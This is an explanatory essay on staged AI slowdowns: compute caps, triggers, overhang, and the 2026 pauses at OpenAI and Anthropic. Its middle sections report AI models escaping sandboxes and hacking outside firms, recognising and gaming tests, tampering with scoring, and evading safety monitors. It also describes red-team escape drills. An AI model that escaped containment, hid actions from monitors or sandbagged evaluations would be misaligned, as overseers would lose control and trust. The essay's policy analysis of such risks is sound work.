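# Staged slowdowns of AI development: starting with narrow limits, widening them, and lifting them in steps

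## What a staged slowdown is and what it can limit

A staged slowdown is a plan to slow AI development one step at a time. It begins with limits on a few activities that look especially risky, such as using AI systems to design better ones. If progress is still too fast, the governments or companies behind the plan extend the limits to more activities, or to inputs that all AI development depends on, such as computing power (*widening*). Once safety work has caught up, they remove the limits in steps, checking the results before each new step (*staged lifting*).

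A slowdown can be staged at its start, its end, or both. A government could stop all training of the most advanced ("frontier") models in a single day and then lift the ban over five years, or it could add restrictions gradually and drop them all at once. Dropping them all at once is a known hazard because chips and research methods keep improving while a limit holds, and developers can exploit the accumulated gains, the *overhang*, as soon as it ends.

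A full pause permits no progress. In 2026, *pacing* became the usual word for something milder. The blogger thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, supports pacing but still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Others want a pause now. Pausing and slowing differ in degree, however. Another blogger, felipecalerof, treats them as points on one scale of braking in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, and a staged plan may well include a pause as one stage.

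A staged slowdown also differs from a fixed rule, such as a permanent ceiling on the size of a training run. Such a ceiling becomes less restrictive over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If efficiency doubled every year, an unchanged ceiling would allow twice as much *effective compute* (physical computing power multiplied by the gain in efficiency) after one year and eight times as much after three. Cheaper hardware would also let more companies and countries afford training runs as large as the ceiling allows.

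### Compute, training and inference

Most proposals target computing power, or *compute*, because outsiders may be able to count it. The United Nations science brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists compute among the most promising things to verify. Methods for inspecting a model's inner workings, by contrast, cannot yet give other parties reliable assurance.

Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. *Training* is the computation that produces or improves a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers in response to data. A *training run* is one such computation, and its size is the total number of FLOP it uses. *Inference* is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question.

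*R&D compute* includes experiments, failed runs and the generation of artificial training data, as well as the final training runs that produce a finished product. Final training runs account for only about 10% of it, according to felipecalerof, whose figure rests mainly on one estimate for one company in one year. The ratio may well differ elsewhere, but if it is even roughly right, most of the computation behind AI progress happens outside final training runs.

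These categories overlap when a company runs thousands of copies of its own model to write code and test ideas for the next one, because the computation is inference and the purpose is research. felipecalerof would count it as R&D whenever the company controls the compute and the output benefits its research. Such work is called *automated AI R&D*, and many of the proposals are motivated by the fear that better AI will speed up the research that produces still better AI, without any need for more chips. The extreme case is called a *software intelligence explosion*.

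### Where a limit can act

The narrowest limits apply to particular research activities. For example, one proposal in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would let companies use AI models for AI research only if those models had finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers would notice no change, but auditors would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research.

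A broader limit covers total R&D compute, for instance through a yearly maximum on the FLOP a company uses to develop AI, including failed runs. This covers the experiments that produce most algorithmic improvements, but it is harder to police than a limit on a few large runs because the work consists of many smaller jobs. An inspector could roughly check R&D compute by subtracting the compute that serves customers from all the compute the company owns. A dishonest company could still label research as inference, or split itself into several firms, each with its own allowance.

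Regulators could instead limit the size of single training runs, for example by forbidding any above 10²⁷ FLOP (a thousand trillion trillion operations). A run that large is hard to disguise as something else. But if final training runs use only 10% of R&D compute, as estimated, limiting them leaves the other 90% free for finding methods that get more out of each permitted run. An R&D cap alone would let a company use its whole allowance on one run, with about ten times the compute it would normally use for final training. For these reasons, felipecalerof would use both limits.

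A slowdown can also limit the supply of chips and data centres. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed that manufacturers stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead, as Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* explains. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, the researchers describe bottlenecks that might make this enforceable, such as the reliance on a single Dutch firm, ASML, for the most advanced machines for printing chips. The effect would come slowly, because chips already in data centres would keep working until someone phased them out. A ban on new data centres is cruder. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, object that it would hold back economically useful AI along with AI research, and cite it as the kind of measure politicians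 might adopt in a crisis if nobody had prepared a better one.

Limiting deployment, the release of a finished model to customers, affects the most people and slows research the least. The US government restricted deployment in the summer of 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models went offline for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Such limits can reduce misuse by outsiders or slow job losses. They affect research only indirectly, by cutting the revenue that pays for it, and the company can keep using the withheld model internally.

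### Caps, minimum shares, taxes and permission

At each layer, a regulator can choose among instruments. A *cap* sets a maximum. A *minimum share* reserves part of a resource for one use, which limits what is left for others. For example, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies might have to spend at least 70% of their compute on inference for outside customers, leaving at most 30% for everything else. A minimum share of 100% would be a pause, because no compute would remain for training.

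A *tax* puts a price on each unit and lets companies decide how much to use. The regulator knows the cost to industry but has to guess the quantity, whereas with a cap it knows the quantity but has to guess the cost. felipecalerof favours caps where harm could arrive suddenly past some level, as with a model that escapes its developers' control, and taxes where harm rises smoothly, as with unemployment. Taxes let the most valuable uses continue. They also restrain companies less over time, since companies will pay more for research compute as the research becomes more profitable, but this relieves some of the overhang.

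Under *conditional permission*, a company may continue only if it can show that continuing is acceptably safe, typically through a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, compares this to requiring a builder to prove that a tower is sound before adding floors. A company that can readily show this loses hardly any time, while one with a serious problem waits until it has fixed it. This approach depends on the quality of the tests. In 2026, evaluators found that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, recognised tests as tests around half the time, so its good behaviour in them is weak evidence that it is safe. A safety checkpoint also tends to apply late, when the dangerous model already exists and hackers could steal it.

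Rodriguez contrasts this with a slowly rising compute ceiling, which takes effect before a dangerous model appears and doesn't require anyone to judge whether a given model is safe. But compute is only a proxy for capability. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, reportedly using a fraction of the compute.

### Triggers

A *trigger* is the measurement or event that starts, widens or relaxes a limit. Tests for dangerous capabilities are the oldest candidate. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier scheme, ties a pause to the results of such tests, which general calls for a moratorium had not done. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that AI labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey shows broad support for the principle among a small group, but it does not specify how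 dangerous the capabilities would have to be.

For a software intelligence explosion, felipecalerof sees no single best trigger and suggests combining several: how much AI tools multiply researchers' output, what share of a company's compute goes to AI systems working on its own research, and how fast scores rise on a broad measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. A central body could deliberate on the readings each time, but this may take too long. Automatic thresholds would act quickly but without judgement, like circuit breakers. A third possibility is a preset schedule that tightens or loosens limits unless somebody overrides it.

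Companies would have reason to game any of these. The AI Futures Project warns that a developer could train its models to underperform on the tests that count. It expects auditors to catch this, for example by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks to see what it can really do and by having AI reviewers search the company's research records for signs of deliberate underperformance.

### Why start narrow, and why not

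Fist and Khan argue that starting with narrow limits need not slow innovation as a whole. If companies held back only the riskiest automated research, talent and compute could move to spreading existing AI through the economy and to defensive work such as patching software. Narrow limits should also be easier to agree on. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up AI research can accept the nine-month rule, because they would expect to lose little by it. A limited start would also let auditors and officials learn the job before the stakes rise. For that reason, all members of the AI Futures Project want a moderate pilot immediately, though they disagree about whether aggressive pacing should begin today.

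The objection to narrow limits is that developers can shift their effort to whatever remains unrestricted. A company under a ceiling on training runs can spend more on algorithms, and one under an R&D cap can disguise experiments as customer service. Waiting for each limit to fail before imposing the next also takes time, perhaps just when AI progress is accelerating. Similarly, the AI Futures Project argues that if a slowdown waits until AI can fully automate software engineering, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones by the time people agree that it can. The group's own sequence starts with a temporary halt to all capability improvements, on the grounds that a halt is simple to enforce and needs almost no preparation. felipecalerof also raises a political worry, without endorsing it, that a government with the means to slow AI development may use them when another policy would work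 better.

### The letter of July 2026

Until the summer of 2026, mainly specialists discussed these questions. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that society may need "the option to buy time", and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

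The letter's site listed 1,171 signatories on 29 July, and the count had reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). A saved copy of the launch-day list has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta; 267 of the 1,134 are anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). These are small fractions of the workforce, at 9.8% for Anthropic and 3.3% for OpenAI, according to a tally based on LinkedIn staff numbers (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories' seniority is more striking, since they include Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

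The signed text does not call for an immediate slowdown or specify which layer to limit, with what instrument, or on what trigger. Nolan called its language "slightly vague", and Fist and Khan also called the word "pacing" vague. thezvi defends the vagueness as necessary for broad support, since people who disagree about the danger can still agree to prepare. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, thought the signatories had understated the risk.

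More specific proposals soon followed. The AI Futures Project published its options the week after the letter, and *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) followed on 6 August with 23 recommendations. On 4 September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote in a letter on the New York State Assembly's site (2026) that coordinated pacing was likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe. By then OpenAI had paused some of its own training. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

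## The partial pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Earlier in 2026, before the training pause that Altman blamed on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had withdrawn an internal model from its own staff. The model could work alone on one problem for very long periods, and it had disproved a conjecture in geometry. But when it met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, while earlier models gave up. In one test it got past a barrier blocking internet access and posted its results publicly, although OpenAI had told it to post them only on an internal channel.

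OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed this kind of behaviour, so the company stopped internal use of that one model. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, the company then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access under monitoring, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI chose the cases, built the monitor and judged the severity of the misses itself.

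### OpenAI's August pause

The Hugging Face breach led to wider stops. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, would reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. At that level OpenAI must have stronger safeguards in place during development as well as before release. This pause came closer than OpenAI's other stops in 2026 to following a trigger fixed in advance.

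OpenAI also paused some of its training, as Heath (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. For two weeks it stopped *reinforcement learning* (RL) aimed at deployment. RL is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. During the pause, OpenAI isolated its training systems more thoroughly, expanded its monitoring and strengthened its alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. Smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls.

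OpenAI delayed larger RL runs for future versions of Astra until it had set higher safety and security requirements for their environments. It restarted the large run it had been holding back on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. OpenAI therefore lifted this pause in stages, over a few weeks. Size cannot have been the only criterion, since the large run restarted before some of the small ones.

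OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, six days after that restart, and its president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The restarted run was for later versions, so the timing, though suspicious, does not prove that the hold was meaningless. The release does show that a hold on training may have little effect on a product that is nearly finished.

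OpenAI justified the release partly with test results. One simulation gave models very hard tasks and the chance to break into surrounding systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to break in in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. However, Astra often recognises when it is being tested, so its result may understate how often it would try this in real use.

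### The September halt

On 20 September, less than three weeks after the release, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the affected run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Tool use lets a model act through other software, for instance by executing code. The pause did not cover less capable models. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, so the decision was entirely OpenAI's.

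During the halt, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal.

OpenAI tested whether it could restart safely by having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to keep them apart. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed RL and internal inference on 1 October, after 11 days. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which does not fit that count.)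 OpenAI has replaced the pause with a narrower limit, under which frontier training runs without internet access.

OpenAI says that it found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. On 22 October, however, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year, which had found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had since patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

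### Anthropic's freezes and restarts

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must have as its models grow more capable. At the start of 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, the third version of the policy dropped this commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy.

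*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the dropped commitment in a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic. Amodei responded with a list of decisions in which the company had made sacrifices to show restraint, including a delay to the Mythos model. thezvi accepts that these decisions involved considerable sacrifice, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

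Anthropic still held back parts of its work after dropping the pledge. In April it froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. New environments were arriving faster than it could vet them, and some runs had accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning, which may teach the model to hide what it is doing. During the freeze, Anthropic rebuilt its review process and flagged over 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could win by cheating, and it readmitted them only after repairs.

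Also in April, Anthropic began a separate security drive. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers switched from model training to safeguards work. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Hardly any other pause at either company began with such definite conditions for ending it.

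These efforts missed a problem in Anthropic's evaluations. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing its records and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The earliest case dated from April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. His office also wrote that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

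Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. It resumed internal tests after moving the riskiest ones onto better-isolated systems and building an automatic filter that blocks a model's attempts to escape. It resumed external tests under new practices: models have no internet access by default, the tests are monitored live, and before the evaluation starts, the model tries to break out under supervision. These rules did not cover customers' use of models with the normal safeguards.

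Anthropic also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks. Most RL had resumed by 31 August, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some environments stayed paused until staff could review them by hand, and others until an updated filter was ready.

An Anthropic experiment gives some support to this selective approach. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating could earn rewards. In simulations, the model tried to escape its test environment, attacked simulated systems, tampered with its own scoring and tried to get around safety monitoring. Several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same cybersecurity simulations. If flawed environments cause much of the misbehavior, closing them could remove a good part of the danger while most training continues. But Anthropic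 does not claim that they cause all of it. It also later acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, so a company cannot rely on such audits alone to decide when to pause.

In its risk report of 14 August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed an internal model that it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

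### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. He also feared that more capable agents would repeat the Hugging Face breach, and thought they could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that current models are an excellent source of insight into what goes wrong with AI, and that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal, training would continue, but companies would take adequate time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

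His first step is to place independent evaluators inside each frontier company, much as bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. The evaluators would have a desk, a badge and about as much access as internal risk teams have. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from their published findings but would have no other editorial control. The company committed to this step immediately.

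In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. This might need an exemption from US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Because legislation takes time, Amodei wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In the third step, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. One possibility was a "speed limit" on AI systems improving AI systems, which Amodei considered barely achievable and compared to the Cold War treaties limiting nuclear missiles.

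Amodei's steps widen participation from one company to an industry to the world, unlike a plan that first restricts risky research and later extends to all training. He did not tie the move from one step to the next to any measurement, and he said the steps need not come strictly in order.

Critics noted that the first step restrains companies very little. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Anthropic had committed only to being monitored, while any actual slowdown always depended on others. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and observes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. A company in that position has an obvious interest in rules that preserve the current ranking. However, the leader would also lose the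 most by slowing down alone, so its preference for coordination could be sincere even though coordination also serves its interests.

Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs the rival xAI, also endorsed the essay but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. By December the evaluators were at work, but thezvi concluded that neither company had given them the full employee-like access it had promised, because both had intellectual property to protect.

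### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of *pretraining*, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. This somewhat weakened the complaint that Anthropic would not slow down by itself. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Small-scale research continued in the meantime, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

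Anthropic had also moved several dozen technical staff to safety and related work in recent months, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and was moving over a hundred more. Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

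General releases of new frontier models were also on hold until Anthropic became better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile repost of news coverage.

Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt once the company has found the model safe for internal use. The wait is about a twentieth as long as the one in the AI Futures Project's similar nine-month rule. It is also far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, which a public agency could extend. METR had just reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, and at that rate a two-week wait slows development only a little. Amodei argues that even a short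 wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor, and says that Anthropic may lengthen it.

Amodei still rejected a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi objected that Amodei had not explained how the company would find that out. The assurance is vaguer than the commitment Anthropic dropped in February.

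### Planned escalation or a series of reactions

OpenAI's stops resemble a staged slowdown in that they widened, from one model at first to some training in August and most work with the top models in September. But OpenAI had begun to relax its limits before the September incident, and it justified the new halt by that incident, not by a finding that the August limits had let progress run too fast. The stops were also a containment measure, giving OpenAI time to secure its systems, after which training could proceed at full speed. Only the use of the Critical threshold looks like a rule applied as written.

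Anthropic's record is more mixed. Its July pauses were plainly reactive, since it discovered its own incidents only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In its April security drive, Anthropic prepared for threats it anticipated and had exit criteria from the start. The November delay comes closest to deliberate pacing because Anthropic chose it without an incident and set a date to review it. Still, neither company had said in advance what would make it widen a narrow limit. Both restarted in a more orderly way than they stopped, often beginning with monitored access or smaller runs.

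### What voluntary pauses can show

The pauses show that a frontier developer can stop a selected part of its work and restart it within weeks. They also gave security staff useful work, as the escapes by OpenAI's agents during the September halt show. It is unknown whether the same repairs would have happened without a pause, because neither company ran a comparison. The pauses were also short. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, though it held some runs longer, while Amodei hoped for a year or two.

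The pauses are weaker evidence about the speed of the field. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker pointed out. OpenAI had quickly matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, but a promise to be inspected sets a company back less than a delay does. Under a slowdown imposed on everyone, no participant would fall behind a competitor that kept going, so each could wait longer. Voluntary pauses therefore probably exaggerate how much slowing down would hurt a company under a general rule, at least if the rule covers its rivals.

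The 2026 pauses also make enforcement look easier than it would be. OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to stop and had their own reasons to want the repairs to work. A company slowing down against its will would have more to gain from relabelling research or moving it elsewhere, and none of the pauses tested whether outsiders could catch that. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". An inspector enforcing a general slowdown would need to know at once when a company resumed training, but in October the public found out three weeks later, when OpenAI disclosed it.

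## The six-month pause proposed in 2023 and the problem of catching up

The partial pauses of 2026 each covered one company, and most lasted weeks. The best-known proposal for slowing AI had come earlier, from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs did not agree quickly, it said governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, and policymakers would begin setting up regulators, liability rules and a way to track large pools of computing power.

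The letter collected 31,810 signatures, but no general pause followed. It did not define "more powerful than GPT-4" or explain how anyone would verify compliance. Nine days after the letter was published, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested a threshold based on training compute, which would have made the pause a temporary ceiling on that compute. The institute conceded that the governance work would take longer than six months, but hoped that a pause would give that work political momentum.

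Nobody had planned what would happen to the ceiling after the six months ended. Although the letter asked for a pause, it quoted with approval an OpenAI statement about someday limiting the rate of growth of compute used for new models. That would be a slowdown, and much of the later criticism amounts to saying that the signatories should have asked for one. The institute has since dropped the fixed period. Its 2025 statement on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) calls for a prohibition that lasts until there is broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support.

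### How an overhang builds up

Better chips and research methods add to the overhang while a limit on training runs holds. When the limit ends, a developer can start a larger run than anyone could have afforded before and get more capability from each FLOP. felipecalerof adds that the prospect of a bigger jump in capability attracts more investment, so budgets may grow too.

The gains from hardware and software multiply. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved roughly every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, six months of research would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.7. If chips also delivered 20% more computation per dollar over the same period (a figure chosen for illustration), a training run on the same budget would have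 about twice as much effective compute after the pause as before it. Five years of software progress alone would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 180.

These figures are less certain than they look. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Over six months, that is between 1.7-fold and nearly 8-fold.

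A ceiling on training runs lets both hardware and software overhang grow. Hardware overhang consists of chips and data centres, which take years to build and are hard to hide. Software overhang consists of methods, which can spread through a published paper or a departing employee. A cap on R&D compute would slow the growth of software overhang.

Confusingly, some people use "software overhang" to mean the improvements that nobody has found yet, as *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* does. In its model, capability is the sum of the logarithms of investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, and explosive progress begins once the sum reaches a fixed level. If software research stops while investment and hardware continue, the world reaches that level with more chips and less efficient software. The first AI systems able to do research then have many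 easy improvements left to find and plenty of hardware to use in the search. A pause in software research therefore enlarges the overhang in this sense, although it shrinks the stock of known but unused methods.

In one run of the model, tripling the rate at which developers used up the room for more investment raised the maximum speed of progress from 24 to 52 factors of ten per year. That run simulated faster spending, and the author extends the conclusion to a pause by analogy. The author stresses that the numbers are illustrative and that the whole exercise took 33 hours. The result is a reason to ask what keeps growing during a pause, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be.

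### Resuming or catching up

*Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, argues that an overhang causes rapid progress later only if two conditions hold. The limit must end suddenly or somebody must evade it, and developers must be able to catch up with where they would otherwise have been.

A developer that pauses for six months and then resumes at its old rate stays six months behind its earlier trend. If it instead catches up completely in the three months after restarting, it makes nine months of progress in those three months. AI Impacts expects the actual outcome to fall somewhere between these cases but does not claim to know where. How much a developer catches up also matters to a leading company thinking of pausing alone, since it would lose little of its lead if it caught up fully.

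If a training run as large as GPT-4's in 2018 would have produced a model nearly as good as GPT-4, then performance depends mostly on compute, and a developer with a stock of new chips could catch up quickly. If the model would have been much worse, then developers depend on knowledge that takes time to gather, some of it only from runs of intermediate size. AI Impacts thinks that a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better for a company that had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier.

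A pause also interrupts several feedback loops. Better models bring in revenue, investors, recruits and useful data, and they help with the research itself. A developer that misses six months of these gains has fewer resources for catching up. However, the 2023 proposal would have let existing products stay on the market and keep earning money. Today's models could also keep helping with research during a pause that covered only new training runs, so this argument that developers would catch up only partly has probably become weaker.

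The six-month pause would have ended suddenly when its term expired. Other limits can end suddenly too, for instance if a court strikes them down or a foreign breakthrough frightens the government into repealing them. AI Impacts advises anyone designing a ceiling to decide beforehand what comes after it, such as safety tests for each large training run or a ceiling that rises gradually.

AI Impacts also argues that an overhang does not matter while a limit is stable and nobody can evade it. That is true by definition, but an overhang makes a limit less stable. As costs fall, more developers can afford to reach the limit, and felipecalerof points out that anyone who exceeds it gains a larger jump in capability. Carlsmith calculates that if efficiency keeps doubling every eight months, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years.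 With a hundredth of the compute, it would need about four and a half years.

At the fastest rate of algorithmic progress that *The Closing Window* cites, a developer with a tenth of the compute would need less than seven months to catch up. The Future of Life Institute had promised that six months would be too short for others to catch up, which seems safe at the slower estimates but leaves little margin at the fastest. Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow during a serious pause, but notes that automated research could speed it up.

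Finally, AI Impacts asks how much worse it is for two years of progress to arrive all at once, after a two-year pause, than to arrive steadily. During the pause, safety researchers cannot study the future models, and schools, employers and regulators cannot adjust to them. The harm also depends on what the pause stops. If it stops only the release of new models, developers can still share those models with safety researchers, who lose much less than the public does.

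### Critical windows

A month of delay is more useful at some stages of AI development than at others. felipecalerof calls the range of capability just below the dangerous level the *critical window*. In this window, researchers can experiment on systems that closely resemble dangerous ones and can use those systems to help with safety work. A slowdown should therefore lengthen the time that AI development spends there.

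A short early pause may not do so. Suppose that, at normal speed, AI would take two years to pass through the window. A six-month pause that ends well before the window delays its start by six months, but the passage still takes two years. If developers are still catching up when they enter the window, and make up four months of lost progress inside it, the passage takes only 20 months, so the pause has shortened the most useful period. Slowing development to half speed from before the window until the end of it would stretch the passage to four years.

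The loss is greatest when the pause is long and strict and ends shortly before the window opens. If the pause ends earlier, developers use up the overhang before it matters. A pause at the level of GPT-4 was therefore probably too early to shorten the window much, or to lengthen it. It would have delayed the dangerous period and given researchers six more months with a fairly weak model.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about timing in a 2026 model. He assumes that safety research progresses at a moderate pace until developers have a system capable of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most kinds of thinking). Once they can study the real system, he assumes, progress is very rapid for weeks or months, stays fast for about a year, and then slows. For a wide range of starting risks, the best policy in the model is to delay deployment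 for some months or a few years once developers have the system. In some scenarios, it is also better to hurry beforehand, so that the period of rapid safety progress starts sooner.

Bostrom assumes the burst of safety progress in his model, so the result isn't evidence that it will occur. This assumption has some informal support from Amodei's claim that current models are an excellent source of insight into what goes wrong, and from the weaknesses that OpenAI's agents exposed during the September halt. Bostrom also counts only the interests of people alive now, for whom every year of waiting carries a risk of dying before advanced AI can extend their lives. Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight, so he favours longer delays. He thinks a year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, which he considers quite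 easy to achieve for at least several years.

Nobody knows where the window is. felipecalerof expects people to be unsure even while they are in it, and sees this as a reason to prefer adjustable limits to a single pause. Staying in the window longer also gives thieves more time to steal a dangerous model and other developers more time to build their own. felipecalerof would still consider a full pause if harm could arrive abruptly, if there were no warning signs, or if preparation needed more time than slow progress could provide. A pause would also make more sense if early safety work were nearly as useful as later work. These conditions are hard to rule out for the risk of losing control of an AI system.

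### How much catching up to expect

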